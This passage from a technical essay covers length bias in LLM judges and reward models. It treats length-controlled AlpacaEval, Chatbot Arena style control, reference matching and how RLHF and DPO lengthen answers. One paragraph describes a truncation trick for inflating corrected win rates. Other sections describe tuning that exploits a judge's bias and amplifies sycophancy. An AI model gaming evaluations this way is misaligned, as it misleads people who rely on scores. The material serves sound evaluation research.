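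These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may do better, but the 2026 results still show sizeable errors. The median answers in Han's experiment missed the 800-character target by 33% in one direction and 22% in the other. Carlon and colleagues found that the length of Qwen3-14B's reasoning hardly changed with the announced limit. When the limit rose from 512 to 16,384 tokens, the median length on GPQA Diamond rose only from about 3,740 to 3,925 tokens. Only 1.9% of the runs stayed within the lowest limit. Models may find it harder to control the length of their reasoning than the length of a reply, so this isn't direct evidence about visible answers.

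Poor compliance with the requested length weakens an experiment in two ways. First, it can shrink the difference in length between the answers. If the researcher asks for 100 and 400 words but gets 180 and 320, the lengths differ by 140 words instead of 300, and the comparison will show only about half of the effect that the full difference would have had. Second, compliance can differ between conditions. If both prompts ask for 150 words, but the plain one gets 150 and the flattering one gets 190, the flattering prompt's answer is still 40 words longer in a comparison meant to hold length equal.

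The tested feature could cause such a difference. In *LIFEBENCH*, scores fell by 13.6 points as the input grew from 1,000 to 8,000 words, so making a prompt much longer might by itself weaken compliance. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which adding, removing or replacing single concepts in a prompt got Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep to a word limit. Experimenters should therefore match the prompts in length here too, and report the answer lengths for every prompt and target. A short trial beforehand can show which targets the model can follow.

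### Why cutting answers short is a bad substitute

Capping the output or trimming answers afterward would keep every answer within the target length, but it would also cut off the ends of longer answers. Han avoided caps because a warning often comes in the final sentence, so cutting the answers would have created the effect being tested. None of the answers in the assigned-length experiment reached the output limit.

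In another part of the study, Han made short training examples by cutting each of 519 long answers at the end of a sentence, at about the length of its rewritten version. The share of answers that asked the user a clarifying question fell from 33.7% to 8.7%, and the share with hedges such as "it may depend" fell from 51.5% to 23.5%. The remaining openings tended to commit to an answer, while the qualifications came later. A judge scoring these openings would be assessing more confident advice than the model had given, even though every sentence was complete.

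The forced stops in the reasoning experiments avoid this problem because they interrupt only the reasoning. The model still gives a final answer, and the researchers score that answer rather than a fragment of a reply.

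## Statistical correction of scores for answer length

To assign lengths, a researcher has to collect new answers. Often, though, the researcher has only existing answers, whose lengths were not controlled, and a judge's scores for them. In that case, the researcher can estimate from the scores how much the judge favors longer answers, then adjust the scores to remove that effect.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

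AlpacaEval is a benchmark of 805 instructions. A chatbot answers each one, and a judge model compares its answer with a fixed baseline model's answer. The judge gives the probability that the chatbot's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the chatbot's *win rate*. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline.

A chatbot could raise its win rate just by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model's ordinary answers with those it gave when asked for as much detail as possible. The detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%, while answers it gave when asked to be concise had a win rate of 22.9%. The paper therefore estimates what a chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

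The first step is to fit this equation to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers the chatbot) = logistic(*θ* + *φ* × tanh(*d* / *s*) + *ψ* × *γ*),

where logistic(*u*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*u*)) turns any number into a probability. The three terms inside the brackets are:

- *Model identity.* *θ* is the difference in general strength between the chatbot and the baseline.
- *Answer length.* *d* is the length of the chatbot's answer minus that of the baseline's, and *s* is the standard deviation of this difference across the instructions. *φ* is the weight of length in the judge's preference. The tanh function keeps the standardized difference between −1 and 1, so each further stretch of text counts for less.
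- *Instruction difficulty.* *γ* describes how hard the instruction is for the baseline, and *ψ* how much this matters for the chatbot in question.

The second step is to set the length term to zero and calculate the probability again.

Suppose that *θ* is −0.4, *φ* is 0.9 and the instruction term comes to 0.1. The chatbot's answer is 600 characters longer than the baseline's, and *s* is also 600. Since tanh(1) is about 0.762, the sum is

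−0.4 + 0.9 × 0.762 + 0.1 ≈ 0.386,

which corresponds to a probability of about 60%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.3 and the probability is about 43%. The chatbot wins this comparison on the original scores and loses it at equal length. Averaging the second probability over all 805 instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. If the answer had been 1,800 characters longer instead of 600, the length term would have risen only from 0.69 to 0.90.

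Dubois and colleagues estimated each instruction's difficulty once, using all the chatbots on the leaderboard, and then fitted the other coefficients separately for each chatbot. Adding a new chatbot therefore doesn't change the other chatbots' scores. The corrected score can still be read as a win rate because a chatbot gets 50% against itself, and the rates for A against B and B against A add up to 100%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would usually break both rules.

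### How well the correction worked

The researchers compared their method with two simpler ones. One divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The other averages the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's with the win rate for shorter answers.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Spread across verbosity prompts | Points gained by cutting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
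| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of longer and shorter answers | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The first column shows the correlation between the models' ranking on Chatbot Arena and their ranking on AlpacaEval. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is based on 38 models and has a *p*-value of 0.07, so it is only suggestive. Arena voters also tend to favor longer answers, which makes their ranking an imperfect target for a length correction. The higher correlation may mean that the judge model favored longer answers more strongly than the voters did.

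The second column shows how much a model's score changes when it gets a request for concise or detailed answers, relative to its average. Here are three of the six models behind that figure, with win rates in percent:

| Model | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed | Concise, corrected | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
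| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The correction removed nearly all of Mixtral's variation. For Claude 2.1, the gap between concise and detailed answers shrank only from 15.2 to 12.1 points. The remaining gap could mean either that Claude's detailed answers were better or that the equation underestimated the effect of length on its scores.

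The last column of the first table concerns a way to cheat, in which a developer cuts every answer to a few characters except those that are clearly better than the baseline's and about as long. All the bad answers are then short, so the regression attributes their low scores to length and predicts that the model would do very well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. They then added a penalty that keeps *φ* small unless the data strongly support a large value, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. The same error can happen without cheating if a model's short answers are mostly refusals.

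On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction mostly helped models with short answers. One version of GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters against the baseline's 2,049, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The biggest losses in rank were among preference-tuned open models. The win rate of one open model with answers of 2,616 characters fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. We would expect this if developers had tuned such models, deliberately or not, in ways that exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

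These scores are now outdated. GPT-4 Turbo is a weak baseline for current chatbots, and a win rate no longer separates models well once most of them win nearly every comparison. The method doesn't depend on that baseline, though, and Dubois and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use it to correct reward models after training.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

People can favor longer answers too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a 2024 post from the organisation that ran Chatbot Arena, describes a correction for the votes on its site. The Arena calculated its ratings with a *Bradley-Terry* model, which turns votes between pairs into a single strength for each competitor:

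P(A beats B) = logistic(*β*_A − *β*_B).

Two models of equal strength each win half the time, and a lead of 1 corresponds to winning about 73% of the votes. Style control adds a term for each of four differences between the answers, namely their length in tokens and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. With only length added, the equation is

P(A beats B) = logistic(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γ* × *z*),

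where *z* is a normalized version of (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give 0.02 before normalization, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens.

The ratings with style control are the *β* values from this larger equation. The style coefficients in August 2024 were:

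| Terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest coefficient. If *z* is measured in standard deviations, as the term "normalized" suggests, an answer one standard deviation longer would get about 56% of the votes against an equally strong model. The coefficient for lists fell from 0.111 to 0.031 once length was included, so most of the apparent preference for lists seems to arise because answers with lists tend to be long.

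When LMSYS included all four terms, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but to 8th when it controlled for formatting alone. A feature with a small coefficient can still matter a lot for a model that uses it much more or less than its competitors.

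LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write answers that are both longer and more accurate, and the regression's estimate of the length effect would include some of the effect of accuracy. LMSYS mentions plans for randomized trials of length and formatting, which would address this.

### Why the length of the prompt remains a problem

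Both corrections compare two answers to the same prompt. This controls for difficulty, since both models get the same task, but not for differences in length between prompts.

If a flattering prompt still does better than its plain version after a correction for answer length, the cause could be either the flattery or the prompt's 40 extra tokens. Adding a term for prompt length to the regression can't separate the two, because every flattering prompt is 40 tokens longer than its plain version. Even with a good correction for answer length, the researcher needs a length-matched control prompt to tell them apart.

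### When one model always writes more

The answers can cause a similar problem. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that a regression needs both long and short answers from each model, a requirement statisticians call *positivity*. If a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's, there are none of the baseline's length to judge, so the corrected win rate is a guess about how good such answers would be.

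The AlpacaEval equation shows how the estimate breaks down. Suppose a chatbot's answers are always 1,500 to 2,500 characters longer than the baseline's, and the standard deviation of this difference is 300. The standardized difference is then at least 5, and tanh(5) is already above 0.999. The length term is practically the same for every instruction, so the data only determine the sum *θ* + *φ*. If the sum is 0.8 and we leave out instruction difficulty, two very different accounts fit equally well:

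- The chatbot is stronger (*θ* = 0.8, *φ* = 0), and its win rate at equal length would be 69%.
- The judge is rewarding length (*θ* = 0, *φ* = 0.8), and the win rate at equal length would be 50%.

The penalty on *φ* favors the first account. It protects against the truncation trick, but when lengths don't overlap, it probably leaves a verbose model's score close to the uncorrected one. Poor overlap may also have affected Han's regression on investment warnings, which reversed the sign of an effect.

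D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their experiments. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate answers from a stronger model, and its answers grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points, the second-largest gain among the 20 combinations of data and training method they tried. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose questions have known answers, the average gain over the whole training run was only 0.5 points on one version and 2.7 on another.

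This is weak evidence for the objection, because the two benchmarks measure different things. In the same experiments, three other models' answers grew by more than 6,000 characters, and their length-controlled win rates changed by −22.3, −0.5 and +1.9 points. If the correction failed for long answers, we might expect large gains for these models too, though answers that grow so much probably have other faults.

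D'Oosterlinck and colleagues propose asking the model for shorter or longer answers until their lengths overlap with the baseline's. This combines a statistical correction with assigned lengths, and it has the same weakness as assigning lengths, because a request for brevity can also change the content. Before fitting the regression, a researcher can at least count how many answers are longer than the baseline's and how many are shorter. If nearly all of them are longer, or nearly all are shorter, the regression has little data on which to base a correction.

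Style control depends less on overlap within each model, because it estimates one length coefficient from all the votes. The adjustment for a model that always writes long answers can therefore draw on votes between other models. However, this assumes that extra length has the same effect whichever model writes it. In the clinical benchmark described earlier, one model's slope was nearly twice the other's on the same questions, so this assumption can be quite far off.

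### Padding and information

A longer answer may contain more padding, more information or both. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly respond to the information. They split the quality of an answer into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

*Desirability* covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. *Information mass* is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy. It tends to rise with the number of words.

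To test whether judges reward length itself, the researchers made GPT-4's answers repeat their content until they were three times as long, without adding information. The longer answers won less than 50% of the time against the originals, though they should have won more often if judges rewarded length itself. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. The win rate rose when the researchers asked for detailed answers without repetition or unrelated details, and fell when they asked for concise ones.

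The tripled answers are an extreme case, though, because a judge might like long answers in general and still dislike seeing the same text three times. The test shows that length alone isn't enough to win, but judges may still favour skilfully padded answers.

If Hu and colleagues are right, a correction that subtracts the effect of length also subtracts some of the credit for useful information. They propose comparing each chatbot answer with a reference answer of similar length instead. GPT-4 writes reference answers in five ranges, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000, and the judge uses the one in the same range as the chatbot's answer. They tested this on GPT-4's answers under three prompts and also asked people to vote. The third prompt asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. The table gives win rates in percent.

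| Prompt | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, regression | People, usual reference | Judge, matched reference | People, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 15.96 | 35.16 | 10.81 | 28.44 | 29.56 |
| Detailed | 65.83 | 54.13 | 61.61 | 55.36 | 56.02 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.16 | 49.37 | 66.70 | 57.81 | 58.88 |

When concise answers are compared with the usual reference, the regression gives a win rate 24 points higher than human raters do. Hu and colleagues take gaps like this as evidence that the method is unreliable. But the raters were comparing answers of different lengths, so their votes include whatever value they place on length. The regression estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long, so we should expect the two to differ.

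The last column is a fairer standard because people compared answers of similar length. The regression is 5.6 points too high for concise answers, 1.9 too low for detailed ones and 9.5 too low for the third prompt. These errors are much smaller than the 24, 7 and 17 points that Hu and colleagues report, but the 9.5-point error still matters, because people preferred those answers even at matched length and the regression scored them as a tie. This suggests that the regression removed some of the effect of quality along with the effect of length. The comparison isn't exact, since matching changes the length of the reference answer, while the regression estimates the effect of changing the length of the chatbot's own answer.

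Matched references have drawbacks too. Answers of 210 and 390 words fall in the same range, so large differences in length remain. Asking GPT-4 for a reference of 100 or 900 words may also affect the reference's quality, and GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the answers.

Hu and colleagues used the matched references to check how much of the benefit of preference tuning comes from length. They compared three sizes of the open model TÜLU 2 before and after this tuning, which lengthened the largest model's average answer from 184 to 267 words. Tuning raised that model's win rate by 8.3 points with the usual reference and by 7.0 with matched references. For the smallest model, matching reduced the gain from 4.7 points to 3.2. Most of the improvement therefore remained after matching, and the share that depended on length was larger for the smallest model.

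### Matching pairs or fitting a line

With two answers to nearly the same request, a researcher can correct for length without a baseline model. Ji and colleagues, who compared requests with and without an assigned role, did so in two ways. The first was to keep only the pairs in which the answer with the role was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the one without it. The second was to keep all the pairs and fit a line of the form

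difference in score = *a* + *b* × ln(length with role / length without role).

The logarithm is zero when the two answers are equally long, so *a* is the estimated effect of the role at equal length. AlpacaEval applies the same idea by setting its length term to zero. The results below use a scale from 1 to 5 and are for the Qwen models, whose answers grew the most.

| Quality measured | All pairs | Pairs of similar length | Fitted line |
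|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Complete, usable procedures | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Correctness in the field | +0.373 | +0.305 | +0.126 |
| Consistency across turns | +0.333 | +0.329 | +0.121 |
| Avoidance of unsupported claims | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

The two methods agree fairly well on the first two rows. They disagree on correctness and consistency, where matching leaves most of the effect and the fitted line removes about two thirds of it. Matching relies on unusual pairs, in which the role didn't make the answer much longer or shorter. The fitted line uses every pair but assumes that a given percentage increase in length always adds the same amount to the score. It isn't clear which weakness matters more, so it is sensible to report both figures.

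Because Ji and colleagues treat length as a mediator, the first column still describes what a user who assigns a role gets.

Roles made the models much worse at following explicit instructions, such as a ban on commas, and answer length explained almost none of this effect. The odds of following such an instruction with a role were 0.124 times the odds without one, and 0.127 times after adjusting for answer length. When a correction changes a result this little, the choice between methods hardly matters.

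### Borrowing a correction from another study

Applying a published estimate of the reward for length to new scores is risky, because the reward can vary with the type of conversation and the number of turns judged. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a doubling of length went with a gain of 0.59 rubric points for single answers to doctors' questions. The same eight judges also scored consultations between a model acting as the doctor and a simulated patient. There, a doubling went with a gain of 0.68 points when the judges saw two turns, 1.15 when they saw four and 1.23 when they saw six.

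The gain from doubling varied by almost a factor of two, even though these were the same consultations cut off at different points and scored by the same judges on the same five criteria. The results table also doesn't specify whether the points are on the scale of the average score (maximum 5) or the total (maximum 25). Anyone who applied the estimate elsewhere could be wrong by a factor of five for that reason alone.

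Longer answers may score higher partly because they are better, so the estimate is more useful as a warning about how large the effect of length could be than as a number to subtract from the scores.

### A length-only placebo

When a study measures a property of the text itself, such as the number of friendly words in an answer, a researcher can check the role of length without fitting an equation. The researcher replaces each answer with a randomly chosen, unrelated text of about the same length, then repeats the whole calculation. The replacements have only their length in common with the original answers.

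Suppose answers to flattering prompts contain 6.0 friendly words on average and answers to plain prompts contain 4.0. The researcher replaces every answer with a randomly chosen one of similar length from a large collection of answers to other plain prompts, and the averages become 5.4 and 4.2. The difference falls from 2.0 words to 1.2, so length alone can reproduce 60% of the original difference. Repeating the replacement a few hundred times shows how much this percentage varies by chance.

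The collection must not contain the tested feature. If most of its long texts were answers to flattering prompts, the replacements would reintroduce the effect of flattery, and length would appear to explain more than it does. The method is also unsuitable for scores that depend on the question, such as correctness, because an unrelated text will nearly always fail. A high percentage shows only that a difference in length is enough to produce most of the result, as in Han's experiment, not that it was the cause.

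## Training experiments on how reward models lengthen answers

A preference for longer answers can distort scores, and preference tuning can also pass it on to the chatbot. Longer answers win more of the comparisons in the data, so the reward model learns to score them higher, and tuning then moves the chatbot towards answers that score well.

### How a reward model picks up length

Preference data can favor longer answers only slightly. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the longer answer in a pair was preferred. The share was 55.7% in WebGPT, where people compared answers to general questions, and 59.6% in Stack, which uses upvotes on technical questions. It was 63.1% in RLCD, where a model wrote both answers, one under instructions designed to make it worse. Some of the longer answers were presumably better, so these shares don't measure length bias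 alone.

A reward model gives each answer a number, *r*. Its training uses the same Bradley-Terry equation as Chatbot Arena's ratings, with *r* in place of a chatbot's strength.

For each pair in the data, the loss is

loss = −ln logistic(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)),

and training makes the average loss as small as possible. The loss is close to zero when the preferred answer has a much higher reward, and large when the rejected one does.

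Suppose that one answer in each pair is twice as long as the other, the two are equally good, and the longer one wins 60% of the time. If *d* is the reward of the longer answer minus that of the shorter one, the average loss is

−0.6 × ln logistic(*d*) − 0.4 × ln logistic(−*d*).

This comes to 0.693 when *d* is 0, 0.673 when *d* is 0.405 and 0.713 when *d* is 1. The minimum is where logistic(*d*) equals 0.6, so *d* = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.405. The reward model therefore learns to add 0.405 when length doubles. If it does so for every doubling, the reward rises linearly with the natural logarithm of length, with a slope of 0.405 / ln(2) ≈ 0.585.

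Real reward models can rely on length far more than the tilt in the data would suggest. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and reward. It was 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack and 0.67 for RLCD, so the correlation was strongest for WebGPT, the dataset with the smallest tilt. This can happen because the correlation also depends on what else affects the reward. The WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time. If it had learned little besides length, even a small effect of length on reward would account for most of the variation in its scores.

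The researchers also followed individual pairs of answers through training. For most pairs, the difference in reward stayed near zero. When the reward model made a confident prediction, it usually favored the longer answer, and it did so in most of its confident mistakes too.

To balance the data by length, Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation dropped to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, but only to 0.62 on RLCD. Perhaps the longer RLCD answers share other features with the preferred answers. Balancing also made the reward models less accurate, and the one for WebGPT got 52.6% of pairs right, barely better than guessing.

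The source of the preference labels can also affect answer length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model tuned on preferences from GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one tuned on preferences from a simple rule based on model size. The paper suggests this is probably because GPT-4o prefers long answers.

### How tuning turns a small preference into longer answers

Tuning usually maximizes

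average reward − *b* × KL(tuned model, starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the tuned model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and *b* sets the penalty for moving. Without a penalty, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. If training finds the best possible solution, the result is

tuned probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × *e*^(reward / *b*).

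So tuning reweights the answers that the starting model could already give. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that a difference in reward changes the relative odds of two answers by a factor of *e*^(difference / *b*). In the example, the longer answer had odds of 1.5 to 1 in the preference data, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.405. With *b* = 0.5, its odds relative to the shorter answer rise by a factor of *e*^(0.405 / 0.5) = 2.25, and with *b* = 0.1 by a factor of about 58. A weak penalty can therefore make the tuned model strongly favor an answer that raters only mildly preferred.

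The effect on length also depends on how much the answers to a prompt varied before tuning. Let *ℓ* be the natural logarithm of answer length. Suppose that, for a given prompt, *ℓ* has a normal distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *s* in the starting model, and that the reward is *g* × *ℓ* plus parts unrelated to length. After tuning, the density of *ℓ* is proportional to

exp(−(*ℓ* − *m*)² / (2*s*²)) × exp(*gℓ* / *b*).

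Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same standard deviation and a mean of

*m* + *g* × *s*² / *b*.

The table applies this to two prompts whose typical answer was 150 tokens before tuning, with *g* = 0.585 and *b* = 0.5.

| *s* | Range of about two thirds of answers before tuning | Shift in mean log length | Typical answer after tuning | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
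| 0.2 | 123 to 183 tokens | 0.047 | 157 tokens | 5% |
| 0.6 | 82 to 273 tokens | 0.421 | 229 tokens | 52% |

The reward model has the same slope in both rows. The second prompt's answers grow more because the starting model produced more long answers to select from.

Subtracting the average shift of 0.234 from both log lengths would leave the first prompt's answers 17% too short and the second's 21% too long. Removing the length term from the reward before tuning would work for both prompts if the slope is the same for both.

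In the flattery experiment, suppose plain and flattering requests both got typical answers of 150 tokens before tuning, with *s* = 0.3 for the plain request and 0.5 for the flattering one. After tuning, the typical answers would be 167 and 201 tokens. A researcher with access only to the tuned model would find that flattery adds 34 tokens. That would be a real effect of flattery on this model, and a length-matched control prompt wouldn't remove it, but it would come from the reward for length rather than a reward for responding to praise.

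The calculation is idealized, since log lengths may not be normal, training may stop before it reaches the best solution, and what a model learns from one prompt affects its answers to others. The slope can also be negative, and then the formula predicts shorter answers. In a test on maths problems in *One Bias After Another* (2026), four of five reward models chose correctly more often when the correct answer was the concise one.

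The general principle needs fewer assumptions. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that, when the pull from the reward is weak, the change in any measured behavior is roughly its covariance with the reward in the starting model, divided by *b*. (The paper uses 1/*b* as its parameter.) For log length, the covariance is *g* × *s*², which gives the same shift as above. For a behavior that is either present or absent, such as agreeing with a user's mistake, the change is proportional to *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is its starting frequency, so a model that almost never agrees with the mistake before training changes little.

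Their experiments concern agreement with false beliefs rather than length. To test this directly for length, one could sample perhaps 50 answers per prompt before tuning, calculate *s* for each prompt, and check whether answers lengthen most on the prompts with the largest *s*². The experiments below compare lengths averaged across prompts, so they test the role of *b* but not of *s*.

### Three datasets and a reward for length alone

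Singhal and colleagues tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama models with each of their three reward models, using PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They then grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after tuning within each bin. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers, is the gain in reward at similar length. The rest of the gain comes from moving to longer answers.

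| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before tuning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after tuning | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain due to length | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The WebGPT figure is the least certain because few answers from before and after tuning had similar lengths. With a penalty three times as large, the lengths overlapped more and the share due to length was 85%. The shares for Stack and RLCD were 44% and 81%. On Stack, the answers were already close to the 256-token limit, so they had little room to grow. Length is also a mediator, so answers of equal length from before and after tuning may differ in other ways.

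In a more striking experiment, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|.

The target lengths were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The comparison also included the longest of eight answers from the untuned model. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models compared each set of answers with the untuned model's ordinary answers. The table gives win rates, with average length in tokens in brackets.

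| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Tuning with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight untuned answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts per dataset, the differences between the first two rows could easily be due to chance. A reward that didn't measure quality did about as well as one trained on thousands of human or automatic preferences.

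The simulated annotators may favor long answers, which would explain only part of these results. On WebGPT and RLCD, the length-only tuning did better than picking the longest answer, even though its answers were shorter. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty keeps the model from adding repetitive text, so the easiest remaining way to write more is to be more descriptive. The poor results on RLCD without the penalty fit this explanation.

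### Attempts to stop the growth

The researchers then tried changes at each stage. The next table shows the average answer length in tokens, with the win rate against standard tuning in brackets. A dash means the reward failed to improve during training or the paper gives no result.

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard tuning) | 230 (50%) | 257 (50%) | 94 (50%) |
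| KL penalty three times as large | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| Rescaled rewards | 128 (49%) | 249 (46%) | 82 (41%) |
| Long answers left out of updates | 127 (48%) | – | – |
| Penalty on length | – | – | 72 (44%) |
| Preference pairs balanced by length | – | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
| Extra pairs with an answer to another prompt as the rejected one | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |
| Only pairs with low-confidence predictions | 141 (44%) | 244 (44%) | 97 (50%) |

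Most changes shortened the answers on WebGPT but usually lowered the win rate somewhat, and the answers nearly always stayed longer than before tuning. The exception was the balanced Stack data, which cut the average to 148 tokens, well below the starting 203, and raised the win rate. The researchers changed the preference data but not the tuning algorithm, so this is good evidence that the data can make answers longer. Balancing worked only on Stack, though, where the balanced reward model was still reasonably accurate.

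Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers. Its reward fell slightly with length (a correlation of about −0.3), and tuning on it didn't lengthen the answers. We would expect this because refusals are usually short.

The larger KL penalty allows a rough test of the formula above. Tripling *b* should cut the shift in log length to a third. Starting from the lengths in standard tuning, this predicts 132 tokens for WebGPT, 220 for Stack and 69 for RLCD, but the actual averages were 120, 250 and 97. The prediction is fairly close for WebGPT and wrong for the other two. The output limit lowered the Stack averages, and possibly the standard WebGPT one, but it doesn't explain the RLCD result. Training ran for only 150 to 200 steps, so the models may not have come close to the best solution for either penalty.

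Rescaling the rewards may partly be another way of changing *b*. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that multiplying all rewards by a number has the same effect as dividing *b* by that number. A value of *b* therefore means little without the scale of the rewards, so researchers can't directly compare penalties between studies.

### A second reward model to absorb length

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, tried to keep length out of the reward by training two reward models together. The main one had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million, learned at a faster rate and received inputs with random noise added, all of which should make it pick up simple cues such as length. The loss applied to their combined score:

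combined score = softmax(ln *r*(main) + ln *r*(small)).

If the small model already accounts for the preference for length, the main model gains little by learning it too. After training, the researchers discarded the small model and tuned the chatbot on the main model's reward.

The paper tested this on three chatbots using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. It doesn't name the unit of length, but the unit is probably characters, because some of the lengths exceed the output limit of 512 tokens.

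| Chatbot | Before tuning | Ordinary reward model | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 502 | 513 | 507 |
| LLaMA | 468 | 503 | 485 |
| Alpaca | 513 | 689 | 586 |

The correction removed 51% to 59% of the added length. Human raters slightly preferred the corrected Alpaca's answers to those from ordinary tuning, with a win rate of 57.5%, counting ties as half a win.

When Shen and colleagues tuned Alpaca on the small model's reward alone, the average answer length was 684, almost the same as the 689 from the ordinary reward. This resembles the result of the length-only reward, but the small model may have learned more than length, since it picked the preferred answer about 67% of the time, nearly as often as the main model. The method could therefore have removed some useful cues along with length.

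The correlation between length and reward was again a poor predictor of how much tuning would lengthen answers. It was 0.39 for BLOOMZ, whose answers grew by 11, and 0.18 for Alpaca, whose answers grew by 176. One possible reason is that, in the formula, growth depends on the slope and on how much answer lengths vary, and the correlation determines neither.

In a separate test on summaries of Reddit posts, removing the KL penalty raised the average output length from 51 to 220. The formula predicts that length grows without the penalty. The growth made these summaries worse, judging by GPT-4, which preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

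### Tuning without a reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the chatbot on the preference data with no separate reward model. It uses the Bradley-Terry loss from above, but replaces the reward with a quantity calculated from the chatbot itself:

implicit reward = *b* × ln(tuned probability of the answer / starting probability of the answer).

Training makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the model learns to write longer answers, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains.

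The form of the implicit reward may add to this. *SteadyThought* (2026) points out that the implicit reward adds up along the answer, because the logarithm of an answer's probability is a sum over its tokens. If training makes every token 1% more probable, the logarithm rises by about 1.5 for a 150-token answer and 3 for a 300-token one. The same change per token therefore changes the loss more when the answer is longer.

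*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. Long answers have tiny probabilities, and the loss is more sensitive to a change in a small probability than to the same change in a large one. Training should therefore mostly change the probability of the longer answer, raising it if that answer is preferred and lowering it if that answer is rejected. Lowering it doesn't necessarily make short answers more likely.

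Unequal sensitivity to the two probabilities doesn't by itself mean that one answer has more influence, because training changes the model's weights, not the probabilities directly. The loss is also equally sensitive to the logarithms of the two probabilities, whatever the lengths. Both points weaken this argument, so the token sum is the safer explanation.

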